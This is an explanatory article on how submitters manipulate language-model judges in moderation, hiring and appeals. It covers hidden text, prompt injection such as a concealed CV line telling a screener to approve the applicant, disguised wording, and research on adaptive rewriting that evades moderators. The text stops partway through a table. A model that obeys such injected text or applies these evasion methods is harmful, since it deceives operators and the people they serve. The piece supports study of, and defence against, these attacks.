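# How people manipulate language models that moderate or judge submitted content

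## How a language model judges a submission, and what the submitter controls

Online marketplaces, social networks, employers, academic journals and courts now use language models to help decide what to do with material that people send them. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. With suitable instructions, it can return a verdict (this post breaks the rule on threats), a score (this essay earns 7 out of 10) or a ranking of job applicants. A model used this way is a *model judge*. The *submitter* is the person who writes or controls the material and stands to gain from a particular verdict. For example, Amazon lists large language models among its tools against fake product reviews. The submitter in that case is whoever wrote the review or paid for it.

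Model judges do two different jobs. *Moderation* means deciding whether content breaks a rule and should be blocked, removed or flagged. *Adjudication* means deciding how good a submission is or which side should win, as in hiring, peer review, grading or a dispute. A submitter facing moderation usually wants the model to miss rule-breaking content that human readers will still understand. In adjudication, the submitter more often wants the model to credit the submission with strengths it lacks.

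### One listing, from upload to appeal

Suppose a seller lists a herbal tea on a marketplace that forbids claims that a food treats a disease. The seller uploads a title, a photo, a description that claims the tea cures diabetes, and a PDF that looks like a laboratory report.

Software first turns all this into text. The form fields are easy to convert, but the PDF is harder because an extraction program has to rebuild the text from the file's internal structure. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) examines how the rebuilt text can differ from the page that a person inspected. Web pages have a similar weakness. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes how a comment in a page's source code stays in the raw text but does not appear on screen, and how an altered font can display one character while the file holds another. *Hidden text* is text that software extracts but a human reader does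 not see.

Next the operator's software builds the prompt, which is everything the model receives. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a Meta study on tasks from the company's production data, write the prompt as

q = concat(I; P; C)

where I is the task instruction, P the policy, C the content, and "concat" means joining the pieces end to end. Their template also includes the account's name, biography, stated country and recent posts. Account holders supply most of that as well, so the tea seller's share of the prompt is larger than the listing itself.

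Putting the rulebook into the prompt is called policy-as-prompt (*Policy-as-Prompt*, 2025). It lets an operator change a rule by editing a paragraph, without retraining the model. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written for a moderation model that applies whatever policy the operator supplies, recommends about 400 to 600 tokens (words or fragments of words) of instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. The guide reports a small but meaningful loss of accuracy as operators add more policies to the same prompt.

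The same guide puts the policy in a "system message" and the listing in a "user message". According to OpenAI's documentation of the underlying format, software writes both messages into a single sequence of tokens, with special marker tokens around each message and a label for its role. The format ranks the system role above the user role where instructions conflict. Training has to teach the model to follow that ranking, because nothing outside the model enforces it. The tea listing also sits in the user message, which in an ordinary chat holds a person's request.

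David C contrasts language models with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A programmer can give a database a command and a value separately, and the database will never run the value as a command. A language model only predicts the next token, with no such separation between instructions and data. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer who wrote a passage largely from its style, even when the role markers contradict it. Whether any design could separate instructions from data completely is a theoretical question.

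The model then generates its answer, which in Liu and colleagues' set-up contains a chain of reasoning, a label (violation or no violation) and a probability for the label. The operator sets a threshold τ, and the listing counts as a violation if the probability of violation reaches τ. For the tea, the model might match the word "cures" to the rule on health claims in its reasoning, then label the listing a violation with probability 0.97.

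A model's stated reasons for a decision deserve some suspicion. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) asks for an explanation and supporting policy quotations in a further turn, after the model has given its decision, so that explanation cannot have produced the decision. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only correct labels during training, the model increasingly wrote rationales to fit the label. A seller who receives such a rationale learns which rule the model cited, but perhaps not why it reached its verdict.

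Ordinary software has to parse the model's answer into a value it can act on. *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (2024) constrains generation so that the model can output only a score on the prescribed scale. This prevents malformed answers, but the submitted text can still push the model into giving an undeserved top score.

The marketplace then publishes the listing, ranks it lower, removes it or sends it to a person. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) describes the usual tiered arrangement, in which an automated moderator screens everything and people may review the doubtful cases. OpenAI adds an earlier tier of small classifiers that select which material to send to the larger model, so a listing they miss never reaches the language model.

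A rule that escalates only low-confidence cases to people can miss errors, because a reasoning model's wrong verdict can look as confident as a right one. Liu and colleagues report that the probabilities of reasoning models bunch near 0 and 1, because the model has often stated its conclusion in its reasoning before it outputs the label. They address this by sampling several chains of reasoning and averaging the results. The model may also influence the cases that do reach a person. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, assigns the model the task of supplying reasons to the human expert in hard cases, so a submission that distorts those reasons could mislead the expert too.

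Finally, the seller appeals, perhaps with an invoice or a new laboratory report. The appeal is itself a submission, and a model may judge it. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) reports on a model that has been used in a live seller-appeal process since 17 January 2026. Its outcomes matched those of human checkers in 97.1% of 136 cases over four weeks, and it never reinstated a seller whom the checker kept blocked. When it could not support a step with evidence, it requested more information instead of deciding. In the mismatched cases, the checkers had used internal tools that the model lacked, such as physical checks of inventory. The sample is small, and agreement with checkers does not show that the model resists forged evidence, which may fool both.

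### A formal definition, and three ways of judging

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a systematic review of 45 studies, define a model judge as a function:

R = P(X, C)

X is the item or items under judgment. C is the context: instructions, criteria, worked examples, the prompt template and any earlier exchange. (In Meta's formula, C stood for the content.) P is the language model with its trained parameters, and R is the result, which may be a score, a label, a ranking, a choice or a written rationale. An earlier survey, *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), wrote the judge as a function of the candidates alone. The newer form is more useful for studying manipulation because it separates what the seller writes (X, or one item within X) from what the operator writes (C). The model still receives both as one sequence.

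A model can score one item at a time, compare two, or rank many at once. Moderation systems normally score one item at a time, while an employer screening resumes could use any of the three methods. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) describes the trade-offs. Scoring 100 resumes individually takes 100 judgments, while comparing every pair takes 4,950. Comparison gives the model a reference point and agrees better with human judges, but it is influenced more by superficial traits such as length and tone. Ranking all the resumes in one prompt takes little compute, but the result depends heavily on the order in which they appear.

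Single scoring seems to be the easiest of these to manipulate with planted text. Al Masoud and colleagues attribute this to competing objectives, because it is easier for a phrase to raise the score of any text judged alone than to make the judge prefer that text to a rival in either position. In a comparison, the submitter also controls only one of the two texts.

### What a submitter can know and do

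Every submitter controls the content they submit, but what other access they have varies between services. An experiment that grants more access than real submitters have will overstate the danger.

Many submitters can see the verdict. A seller notices when a listing disappears, though an unannounced drop in its search ranking is harder to detect. Some submitters also see the reasons for the verdict. *Risks & Benefits of LLMs & GenAI for Platform Integrity, Healthcare Diagnostics* (2025) describes a design in which the seller receives a model-generated explanation of which policy clause the listing broke, then revises and resubmits it. Honest sellers need this explanation, but dishonest sellers can use it to learn which sentence to disguise. Operators can limit the detail that submitters see. For example, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page reserves the model's raw reasoning for developers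 and safety practitioners.

The number of attempts a submitter gets also matters. Marketplace sellers can often post again within minutes, while a job applicant may get only one attempt per vacancy. A submitter who changes the text in response to earlier verdicts, or to a known defence, is an *adaptive attacker*.

A submitter with some technical skill can also test drafts on a different model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* announces a moderation model that anyone can download under a permissive licence. Our tea seller could download it, paste in the marketplace's public rules and test a hundred drafts without the marketplace noticing. This helps only if the results carry over to the marketplace's own model, as they sometimes do. In an experiment that Al Masoud and colleagues review, short phrases that researchers found with a small open model also raised the scores that larger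 models gave.

Ordinary submitters do not have access to the operator's prompt. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) separates a *content-author attack*, in which the attacker only submits text for evaluation, from a *system-prompt attack*, in which the attacker can tamper with the judge's instructions. The tea seller can mount only the first, because the second requires an insider or a break-in. System-prompt attacks succeeded more often in the paper's tests, so a success rate averaged over both is a poor estimate of what a seller could achieve. Attacks that rewrite the scoring criteria or corrupt the judge's training data are also mostly out of a seller's reach.

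### The main routes to a different verdict

A submitter uses *disguised wording* to rewrite forbidden content so that people still understand it but the model judge misses it. For example, a seller might describe the tea as a drink "for those whose blood runs too sweet". *EVADE-Bench* (2025), a test set built around e-commerce, lists the tricks sellers use: split words, euphemism, and cropped or distorted product images.

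In *prompt injection*, a submitter includes text that is meant to make the model judge act on it instead of only assessing it. When that text gives a command, the technique is called *instruction injection*. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve them for interview.

*Data injection* also relies on hidden text, but the text contains no command, so a filter that looks for commands will miss it. The candidate hides a list of programming languages he or she has never learned, and the model counts them as qualifications.

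Persuasion uses text that anyone can see. A seller can mention one safety certificate, or can pile up expert endorsements, awards and claims that everybody trusts the brand. *SCI-Defense* (2026) proposes a detector for manipulated product descriptions, and its scoring guide separates roughly these two cases. The guide classes a single, plainly stated certificate as information and several authorities cited together to press for a choice as manipulation, though plenty of honest advertising falls near the line between them.

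Dilution means surrounding the passage that matters with a large amount of other text. The seller puts the one sentence about diabetes among forty paragraphs on the history of tea, hoping that the model will judge the submission by the harmless paragraphs.

The last route is to exploit inconsistent verdicts. A model may pass a listing it blocked the day before, or judge it differently under another product category, so the seller posts the same tea repeatedly and keeps whichever version passes. If each attempt passed independently with probability 0.1, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, since the same text tends to trigger the same rule.

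### Counting errors and successful attacks

Suppose the marketplace's judge processes 1,000 listings, of which 100 really do break the rule on health claims. The counts are invented.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The 45 acceptable listings that the judge flagged are *false positives*. One might be a tea whose label correctly warns that it does not treat diabetes. The *false positive rate* is the share of acceptable listings that the judge flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flagged listings that break the rule, here 80 of 125, or 64%. *Recall* is the share of rule-breaking listings that the judge flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. With a higher threshold τ, the judge usually flags fewer acceptable listings but misses more violations.

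The *attack success rate* is the share of manipulated submissions that get the verdict the submitter wants, under the test's own definition of success. If the sellers of the 80 flagged listings rewrite them and 20 now pass, the attack success rate is 20 of 80, or 25%. Recall falls to 60% and precision to 57%, even though the judge treats honest sellers as before. A tester who has all 100 rule-breaking sellers rewrite their listings and counts every pass as a success could report 40% for the same judge, because the 40 passes would include 20 listings that would have passed without the rewrite.

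Definitions of success vary too. Maloyan and Namiot count an attack as successful if it changes a score by at least 2 points or changes the verdict in a comparison. An attack that raises an essay's score from 3 to 5 out of 10 therefore counts as successful even if the pass mark is 6.

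## What theory predicts when submitters respond to the judge

The error rates in the tea seller's marketplace apply to listings that sellers have already written. Once sellers learn how the judge behaves, they write different listings, and the old rates no longer apply. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people optimize for it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies the law to research funding, where applicants who know how a model scores proposals can tailor them to the model at the expense of scientific merit.

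### Spam filters and the price of a disguise

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled spam filtering as a game in *Adversarial Classification*. The spammer gains a fixed amount for each spam message that gets through and loses some of it for each change made to the message. The spammer's best plan is to find the changes that beat the filter with the smallest total loss, and make them only if that loss is less than the gain. Part of the loss arises because a heavily edited message may no longer sell the product.

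The test used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. A basic filter, which adds up the evidence each word gives for or against spam, missed 94 of the 481. When a simulated spammer could add about 20 innocent words to each message, the same filter missed all 481. A second filter, which calculated how a spammer would have altered each message, missed 93 and flagged no legitimate mail.

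That recovery assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter's rule. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* called perfect knowledge of the filter unrealistic and gave efficient methods for working out a simple filter's rule. Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds, and it never settled. Words that made spam look innocent became suspicious once spammers used them, then looked innocent again after spammers dropped them.

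### Moving the cutoff

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) extended the idea to people who may be breaking no rule. Its example is a school that admits children partly by the number of books in their home, because that number predicts success. Parents who learn this can fill an attic with unread books.

In one theoretical model, a "Jury" publishes a rule, and a "Contestant" who has seen it may change submission x into y at a cost c(x, y). The Jury does well when its verdict matches the true quality of the original x. The Contestant receives −1 for rejection and +1 for acceptance, and so will make a change that turns rejection into acceptance whenever it costs less than 2.

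To simplify the scale, let passing be worth 1 and failing 0, and let each unit of added score reduce a submitter's payoff by c. Raising a score by d is then worthwhile if c × d < 1, so every submitter less than 1/c below the cutoff does so. Suppose the marketplace scores listings from 0 to 1 and wants to feature those with a true score above 0.6.

| Cost per unit (c) | Distance worth moving (1/c) | Best cutoff | Who passes |
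|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | True score above 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | True score above 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | None sorts | Everyone |

With c = 5, a cutoff left at 0.6 would pass everyone above 0.4. Raising it to 0.8 restores the sorting, because only sellers above 0.6 gain from raising their scores that far. With c = 0.5, a seller whose listing deserves 0 can get a perfect score at a cost of 0.5 and still come out 0.5 ahead. The marketplace would need a cutoff of 2.6, but the scale stops at 1. In general the cutoff has to rise by 1/c, which is possible here only if c is at least 2.5.

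Even where the higher cutoff works, it burdens deserving sellers. A seller with a true score of 0.65 has to spend the equivalent of 0.75 of the prize to reach 0.8, and one who refuses to polish the listing fails. The higher cutoff assumes that every seller games the judge. Hardt and colleagues tested how much this assumption matters on spam data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, by allowing the amount of gaming to differ from their prediction. Their rule was more accurate than a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming.

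A shifted cutoff is provably close to the best possible rule when each version of a submission has a set level of effort and changing one version into another takes the difference between their levels. If the effort needed for each change can be arbitrary, finding a rule close to the best is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends a similar result to finding rules that only need to be better than slightly different ones. A judge can also decline to decide, as when a marketplace sends a listing to a person. In the model of *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025), judges tend to decline more often when submitters are strategic.

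### What language models do to the cost

Gaming raises the score without improving quality. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) contrasts gaming with a case that Kleinberg and Raghavan studied in 2019, in which people can respond to a rule by getting better. A school, for example, would be glad if its rule made children read. The important quantity is therefore how much effort it takes to gain a point by gaming compared with improving.

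Language models probably reduce the effort needed to manipulate a verdict. Because they read free text, a single sentence can change a verdict that would otherwise take years of work experience to change. A submitter can also have another model write fifty versions of a listing in a few minutes and test them in private. This is an inference from how the systems work. Dalvi's and Hardt's groups both took the effort as given, and neither measured it for text that a language model judges.

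The argument fails in several situations. A disguise has to leave the message usable, so a tea seller gains nothing from a disguised claim about diabetes that customers can't decode. When Dalvi and colleagues allowed their spammer only to swap words for synonyms, the basic filter missed 408 messages instead of 481. Gaming also stays difficult or risky if the verdict depends on something outside the text, such as a physical check of inventory, or if a seller who is caught loses the account. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies audit risk as the missing lever. Complying is sometimes easier than any trick, since a seller who does not need the health claim can delete it.

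The cost of manipulation can also change over time. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) drops the usual assumption that this cost is fixed and lets it depend on the judge's past decisions. For example, a marketplace that explains each rejection may make the next disguise easier. A judge can respond by keeping its rule secret, but Hardt and colleagues doubted that the secrecy would last, since rules leak and outsiders can infer them from verdicts.

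### One channel for instructions and data

Where prompt injection works, it takes about as little effort as gaming can. An operator would like to rule it out completely, but Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that this is impossible for models of the usual design. They want to guarantee that two inputs with the same meaning for the task lead to the same decision. They have in mind decisions such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool, but the same property can be required of a pass or fail verdict. A listing with an added line addressed to the judge still describes the same tea, so the verdict should not change.

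Their argument has four premises:

1. The model turns every token into a list of numbers using a single table. The word "should" gets the same numbers whether the operator or the seller wrote it.
2. Later stages therefore have to infer from the numbers who wrote what. If the numbers for trusted and untrusted text overlap at all, even the best possible detector sometimes gets it wrong.
3. The verdict comes from internal states that mix in both kinds of text. Each state is a weighted sum over the tokens the model is attending to, and the seller's tokens are among them.
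4. Training covers a finite number of examples, while a seller can phrase or encode the same content in endless ways. Training therefore cannot certify that the verdict stays the same for all of them.

The second premise has an exact form. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. At TV = 0.98 the best detector is wrong 1% of the time.

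This second premise is the weakest part of the argument. The numbers in the table clearly overlap, since both parties use the same words. Deeper in the model, each token's numbers also reflect its position and the role markers around it, which could in principle separate the two groups completely. Pant and colleagues assume that they do not. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that models judge authorship largely by style, which makes the assumption believable for the models they tested but does not prove it for every model that someone could train.

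The conclusion is also limited to guarantees. A system without one might still fail only once in a million attempts, and Pant and colleagues accept that some defences work better than others. They compare the problem to buffer overflows, in which an attacker writes data into a computer's memory and the machine runs it as code. Engineers needed roughly three decades and several layers of protection to bring these attacks under control.

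One reply is to train the model to prioritise the operator's instructions. This can make injection much less likely to succeed, but it leaves the shared pipeline in place, so the argument still applies. Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, regards this training as the strongest evidence that separation works, but adds that an employer renting a model over the internet usually cannot retrain it. His own defence instead marks off the resume within the prompt.

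A more radical response is to change the system's structure. Pant and colleagues exempt systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, block attention from one to the other, or leave the decision to an outside program. These designs suit an assistant that should never follow a web page's instruction to send an email. They are harder to apply to a judge, because its verdict has to depend on the submission, although a designer can limit how the submitted text affects it. For instance, a model could extract the years of experience from a resume, and ordinary code could then compare that number with the job's minimum.

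Operators can also restrict the judge's answer to fixed fields, but the top score is still a permitted answer. Akdemir and Levy (2025), of the job site Indeed, illustrate an attack on a resume system whose output is several fields, each with a fixed set of categories.

None of these replies helps against false evidence. Suppose that all of them work perfectly, and a candidate with five years of experience writes "ten". The resume contains no command, the model correctly extracts 10, and the code correctly passes the candidate. Nothing has gone wrong by Pant and colleagues' definition either, because a resume claiming ten years differs in meaning from one claiming five, so the verdict is allowed to differ. Barach concedes that his reply doesn't address fabricated claims in visible text, which he treats as a verification problem. Software can detect that a claim is hidden, but the risk to a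 candidate who lies in visible text depends on whether anyone calls the previous employer.

### When many applicants inject

Barach cites an experiment that comes close to testing the economic theory. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, asked two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, to rank ten invented resumes for an IT support job. They added one of two visible sentences to some of the resumes. One praised the candidate in general terms, the other ordered the model to rank the candidate above everyone else, and neither added a qualification.

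In one pool, all ten candidates had five years of experience, the minimum for the job. In the other, five candidates had ten years and the rest had the minimum. The table gives the number of places gained when a single candidate injected, averaged over 100 rounds, and, in brackets, the share of trials in which the candidate moved up.

| Injecting candidate | DeepSeek, praise | DeepSeek, command | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, command |
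|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pool | 4.2 (86%) | 4.1 (85%) | 0.6 (7%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| Mixed pool, 10 years | 1.5 (59%) | 2.0 (79%) | 0.1 (14%) | 1.0 (49%) |
| Mixed pool, 5 years | 3.0 (41%) | 6.5 (93%) | 0.0 (7%) | 2.6 (46%) |

The average starting place in a pool of ten is 5.5, so a candidate who always finished first would gain 4.5 places on average. DeepSeek's figures in the equal pool are close to that maximum. Baxi and colleagues conclude that injection is weaker on average when candidates differ in quality. That holds for three of the four columns. The exception is the command on DeepSeek, where the average gain across both groups in the mixed pool is 4.2 places, slightly more than in the equal pool, and the less experienced candidates gained most.

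Baxi and colleagues then increased the number of injecting candidates, running 30 rounds per setting. In the equal pool, DeepSeek's gains shrank steadily and almost disappeared once about eight of the ten resumes contained the sentence. Some of this decline is unavoidable because, if k candidates inject and the model puts all of them at the top, their average gain is (10 − k)/2 places, or 2.5 for five candidates and 1 for eight.

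Crowding does not seem to fully explain the result. If DeepSeek had still ranked all eight above the other two, more than half of the eight should have moved up, but the reported success rate was near zero. The model probably gives little weight to a sentence that almost every resume contains.

Candidates who do not inject may still fall in the ranking, because one candidate can rise only if another falls. If eight injectors rise a quarter of a place on average, the other two fall one place on average. Baxi and colleagues did not measure these losses. Their results come from one job, two fixed sentences and two models that are no longer near the frontier, so the direction of the effects is more informative than their size.

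The collapse differs from what Hardt and colleagues' model predicts, because in that model anyone who clears a cutoff passes, however many others do. Moderation mostly works that way. If a thousand sellers discover the same euphemism, they can all pass until the marketplace changes its rule. Hiring is closer to the model in *Strategic Ranking* (2021), in which applicants compete for limited places and each one's best effort depends on what the others do. That model reaches equilibrium when no applicant can do better by changing only their own effort.

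The experiment fits the ranking model's central idea that the value of gaming depends on how many others do it. It does not test the equilibrium, because the researchers decided who would inject. If injecting has almost no downside, the theory predicts that applicants will keep doing it as long as leaving the sentence out would lower their rank, even after the average gain falls to zero.

The order of candidates at that point is also untested. In the ranking model described in *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022), an applicant's score is the product of one term for effort and one for underlying rank, so equal effort by everyone leaves the original order intact. Universal injection might likewise put the experienced candidates back on top, but Baxi and colleagues let only one experience group inject at a time in the mixed pool.

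## Experiments on disguised wording in content moderation

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) tested disguised insults on Perspective, a classifier from Google and Jigsaw that scores how rude or disrespectful a comment is. They took nine insulting phrases from Perspective's demonstration website, where the scores ranged from 79% to 91%. After they misspelled the insults or put dots or spaces inside them, the scores fell to between 2% and 20%. They also found signs that a change that worked in one phrase was likely to work in others, so an attacker could compile a dictionary of such changes.

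The attacker in this test saw only the scores and kept trying changes until one worked. Random misspellings were less effective. The nine hand-picked successes show that the weakness existed, but not how often such changes would work. Hosseini and colleagues also found the opposite error. When they inserted "not" into the same phrases, the scores stayed between 65% and 84%. A year later, *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (2018) undid the misspellings before scoring and restored the high scores. That repair cannot fix the negation error, which involves no misspelling.

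*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests hate speech detection with a fixed set of 3,728 short cases instead of scattered examples. Eighteen of its tests cover ways of expressing hatred, and eleven cover acceptable sentences that resemble hateful ones. Perspective flagged 98.6% of the sentences that stated hatred plainly. Across five kinds of altered spelling, it flagged between 68% and 89%, while two classifiers built on BERT, an early language model, flagged between 38% and 70%. But Perspective passed only 3.8% of sentences that negated a hateful statement, and it wrongly flagged most reclaimed slurs.

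The spelling results look much better than those of 2017, probably in part because Röttger and colleagues used a fixed set of misspellings rather than searching for ones that fooled Perspective. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports no significant improvement in Perspective since 2017. It concentrates on negation, where Perspective did worst in HateCheck.

Perspective's last day of service will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which gives lower demand for a standalone tool as a reason. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, recommend that forums move to general language models. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) treat the closure as a loss of measurement infrastructure. After the closure, nobody will be able to rerun the old attacks on the original system, but the tests can still be used on other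 systems. For example, *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) applied the HateCheck approach to ChatGPT.

### Why readers recover what a model misses

*SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tests 12 models on Chinese text with altered characters and separates three kinds of error: misreading the characters, reading them correctly but failing to recover the word they stand for, and recovering the word but giving the wrong verdict. People can work out the word from the characters' sound or shape, or from shared knowledge, and each kind of disguise relies on one of these.

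Sound-alikes replace a forbidden word with one that sounds like it. A reader who sounds out the text recognizes the forbidden word, but the model receives the tokens of a different word, one that appeared mostly in harmless contexts in its training data. Chinese has many such substitutes because many characters share a pronunciation.

Many Chinese characters consist of parts that are also characters, so a writer can disguise a character by splitting it into parts and placing them side by side. Readers can still recognize the original by its shape, but the text file contains two unrelated characters. An image of the same post preserves the shape, which is one reason to test models on matched text and images, as *SinoGlyphBench* does.

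A language model may treat a common word as a single token, but a symbol or space in the middle splits the word into several tokens, which the model represents with different numbers. Wei, Liu and Erichson (2024), in *Emoji Attack*, call the resulting error *token segmentation bias*. They used a small separate model to measure how far a split moved a word's representation. The further it moved, the less likely Llama Guard, a moderation model from Meta, was to flag the phrase.

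Coded terms disguise meaning without any misspelling. Understanding them depends on what a community knows, and a new term may be more recent than the model's training data. Professional jargon can have the same effect in English. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows this with financial terms that guard models for chatbots may not understand.

Switching languages or scripts within a post can also cause a model to miss rule-breaking content that a bilingual reader would easily understand. The model may have been trained on few examples of rule-breaking posts in one of the languages, or in a mixture of both.

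All these disguises risk making the message harder for human readers to understand too. *Harder to Defend* (2026) offers some evidence that this effect can be small. Three annotators with a background in Chinese linguistics rated machine-written abuse on five-point scales. Rewriting the abuse to make it less direct raised its average rating for implicitness from 3.47 to 4.00 and for likely evasion from 3.03 to 3.77. Its harmfulness rating also rose. The evasion rating is only the annotators' guess about what a moderation system would miss.

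### EvoHarmBench: twelve rounds of rewriting

HateCheck's test cases are fixed, whereas an adaptive attacker revises a post after each block. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Alibaba Group, simulates this kind of attacker. It started with 5,002 posts from Chinese e-commerce, social media and local-service platforms, all of which had passed a platform's moderation before a user reported them. A language model picked out posts that showed deliberate disguise, and moderation experts wrote down what each one meant and how its writer had disguised it. Two experts labelled each post independently, and a third checked the result.

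The posts fall into five categories of about 1,000 each: pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and traffic diversion. Traffic diversion means drawing users away from the platform, for example by giving them a private contact number. Jian and colleagues grouped posts with similar meanings and disguises into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts. Each cluster has a single rewriting strategy, which must work on many posts to score well.

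Each round has four steps:

1. A rewriting model applies the current strategy to every post in the cluster.
2. The moderator under test passes or blocks each rewrite and gives a short reason.
3. A comparison model receives the original and the rewrite, and rates from 1 to 5 how well the harmful meaning survives.
4. A reflection model uses the verdicts, reasons and ratings to diagnose whether the strategy is too obvious or too obscure, then proposes a new one.

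The new strategy replaces the old one only if it raises the cluster's score. For each post x, let b be 1 if the rewrite passes and 0 if the moderator blocks it. Let c be the comparison model's rating converted to a scale from 0 to 1, so c = (rating − 1)/4. For a cluster of n posts and a strategy s,

Score(s) = (1/n) × Σ b(x) × c(x)

The headline result uses a simpler measure, the share of rewrites that succeed. Jian and colleagues call this *ASR@Readable*, where ASR stands for attack success rate. A rewrite succeeds if b = 1 and c ≥ 0.5, which means that it passes and has a rating of at least 3.

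Suppose a cluster holds four tea listings. Three rewrites pass, with ratings of 4, 3 and 2, and the moderator blocks the fourth, rated 5. The score is (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0)/4, or 0.375. Although 75% of the rewrites pass, ASR@Readable is 50%, because the rewrite rated 2 is too obscure to count.

The next table gives the results for seven large models, in percent. The "Original" column shows the share of the 5,002 posts that each model missed without rewriting, under the same moderation prompts. The other columns show ASR@Readable after twelve rounds.

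| Moderator | Original | Rewritten | Pornography | Abuse | Spam | Gambling, fraud | Traffic diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7 | 73.1 | 78.9 | 46.8 | 65.8 | 97.7 | 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2 | 73.2 | 85.2 | 57.4 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 73.0 | 94.3 | 48.3 | 72.4 | 71.2 | 81.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5 | 82.8 | 93.2 | 62.2 | 86.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 |
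| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6 | 85.4 | 94.8 | 73.1 | 81.8 | 97.6 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3 | 86.2 | 96.7 | 71.1 | 86.8 | 95.1 | 82.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3 | 88.8 | 98.5 | 78.6 | 91.6 | 90.5 | 87.2 |
| Average | 38.4 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 62.5 | 78.0 | 89.8 | 82.2 |

Rewriting roughly doubled the failure rate of every model. The rates rose mostly in the early rounds, then levelled off. The baseline contains no rewriting, so the 42-point average increase combines the effect of rewriting at all with the effect of repeating it.

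Abuse was the hardest category to disguise. Jian and colleagues suggest that pornography and gambling give writers more room for coded expressions. Another possible reason is that an insult loses its force when the target has to decode it, while an advertisement still works if the customer can recover the contact details. Models with the same overall result differed greatly by category. GPT-5.5 missed 97.7% of rewritten gambling and fraud posts and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 71.2%, but Gemini missed more of the rewritten pornography posts.

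Warning the moderator about disguised wording was not enough to prevent failures. The prompts for pornography, gambling and abuse all mention sound-alikes and other evasive spellings, but two of these three categories had the highest failure rates. The prompts for spam and traffic diversion contain no such warning.

Three small open models did even worse, averaging 91.2% across their original and fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning means further training on examples of the task. Jian and colleagues used 5,000 real posts from a production moderation platform, half of them harmful, and trained each model to answer yes or no.

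| Model | ASR@Readable before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% |

Fine-tuning cut Qwen3-4B's failures on pornography from 98.6% to 79.0%, a larger improvement than the averages show, but the model's failures on spam and traffic diversion rose slightly. Jian and colleagues conclude that training on fixed moderation data transfers only weakly to attackers who adapt. That seems right for these three models, but the paper gives no results for them on the original posts, so it is unclear whether the training taught them much about ordinary violations. Results might also differ for larger models or with training on successive rewrites.

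### How far the 80% figure can be trusted

All 5,002 posts had already got past a platform's moderation, so the 38.4% baseline doesn't measure how much ordinary rule-breaking content these models miss. The baseline is also somewhat encouraging for operators, because the seven models caught about 62% of posts that had previously escaped moderation. The 80.3% figure likewise describes posts by people already skilled at evasion, which a machine then disguised further.

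The result also depends heavily on the attacking model. In the main experiment, Jian and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to rewrite, compare and reflect. They then kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator and changed the model in those three roles.

| Model in the attacking roles | ASR@Readable against Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 73.0% |
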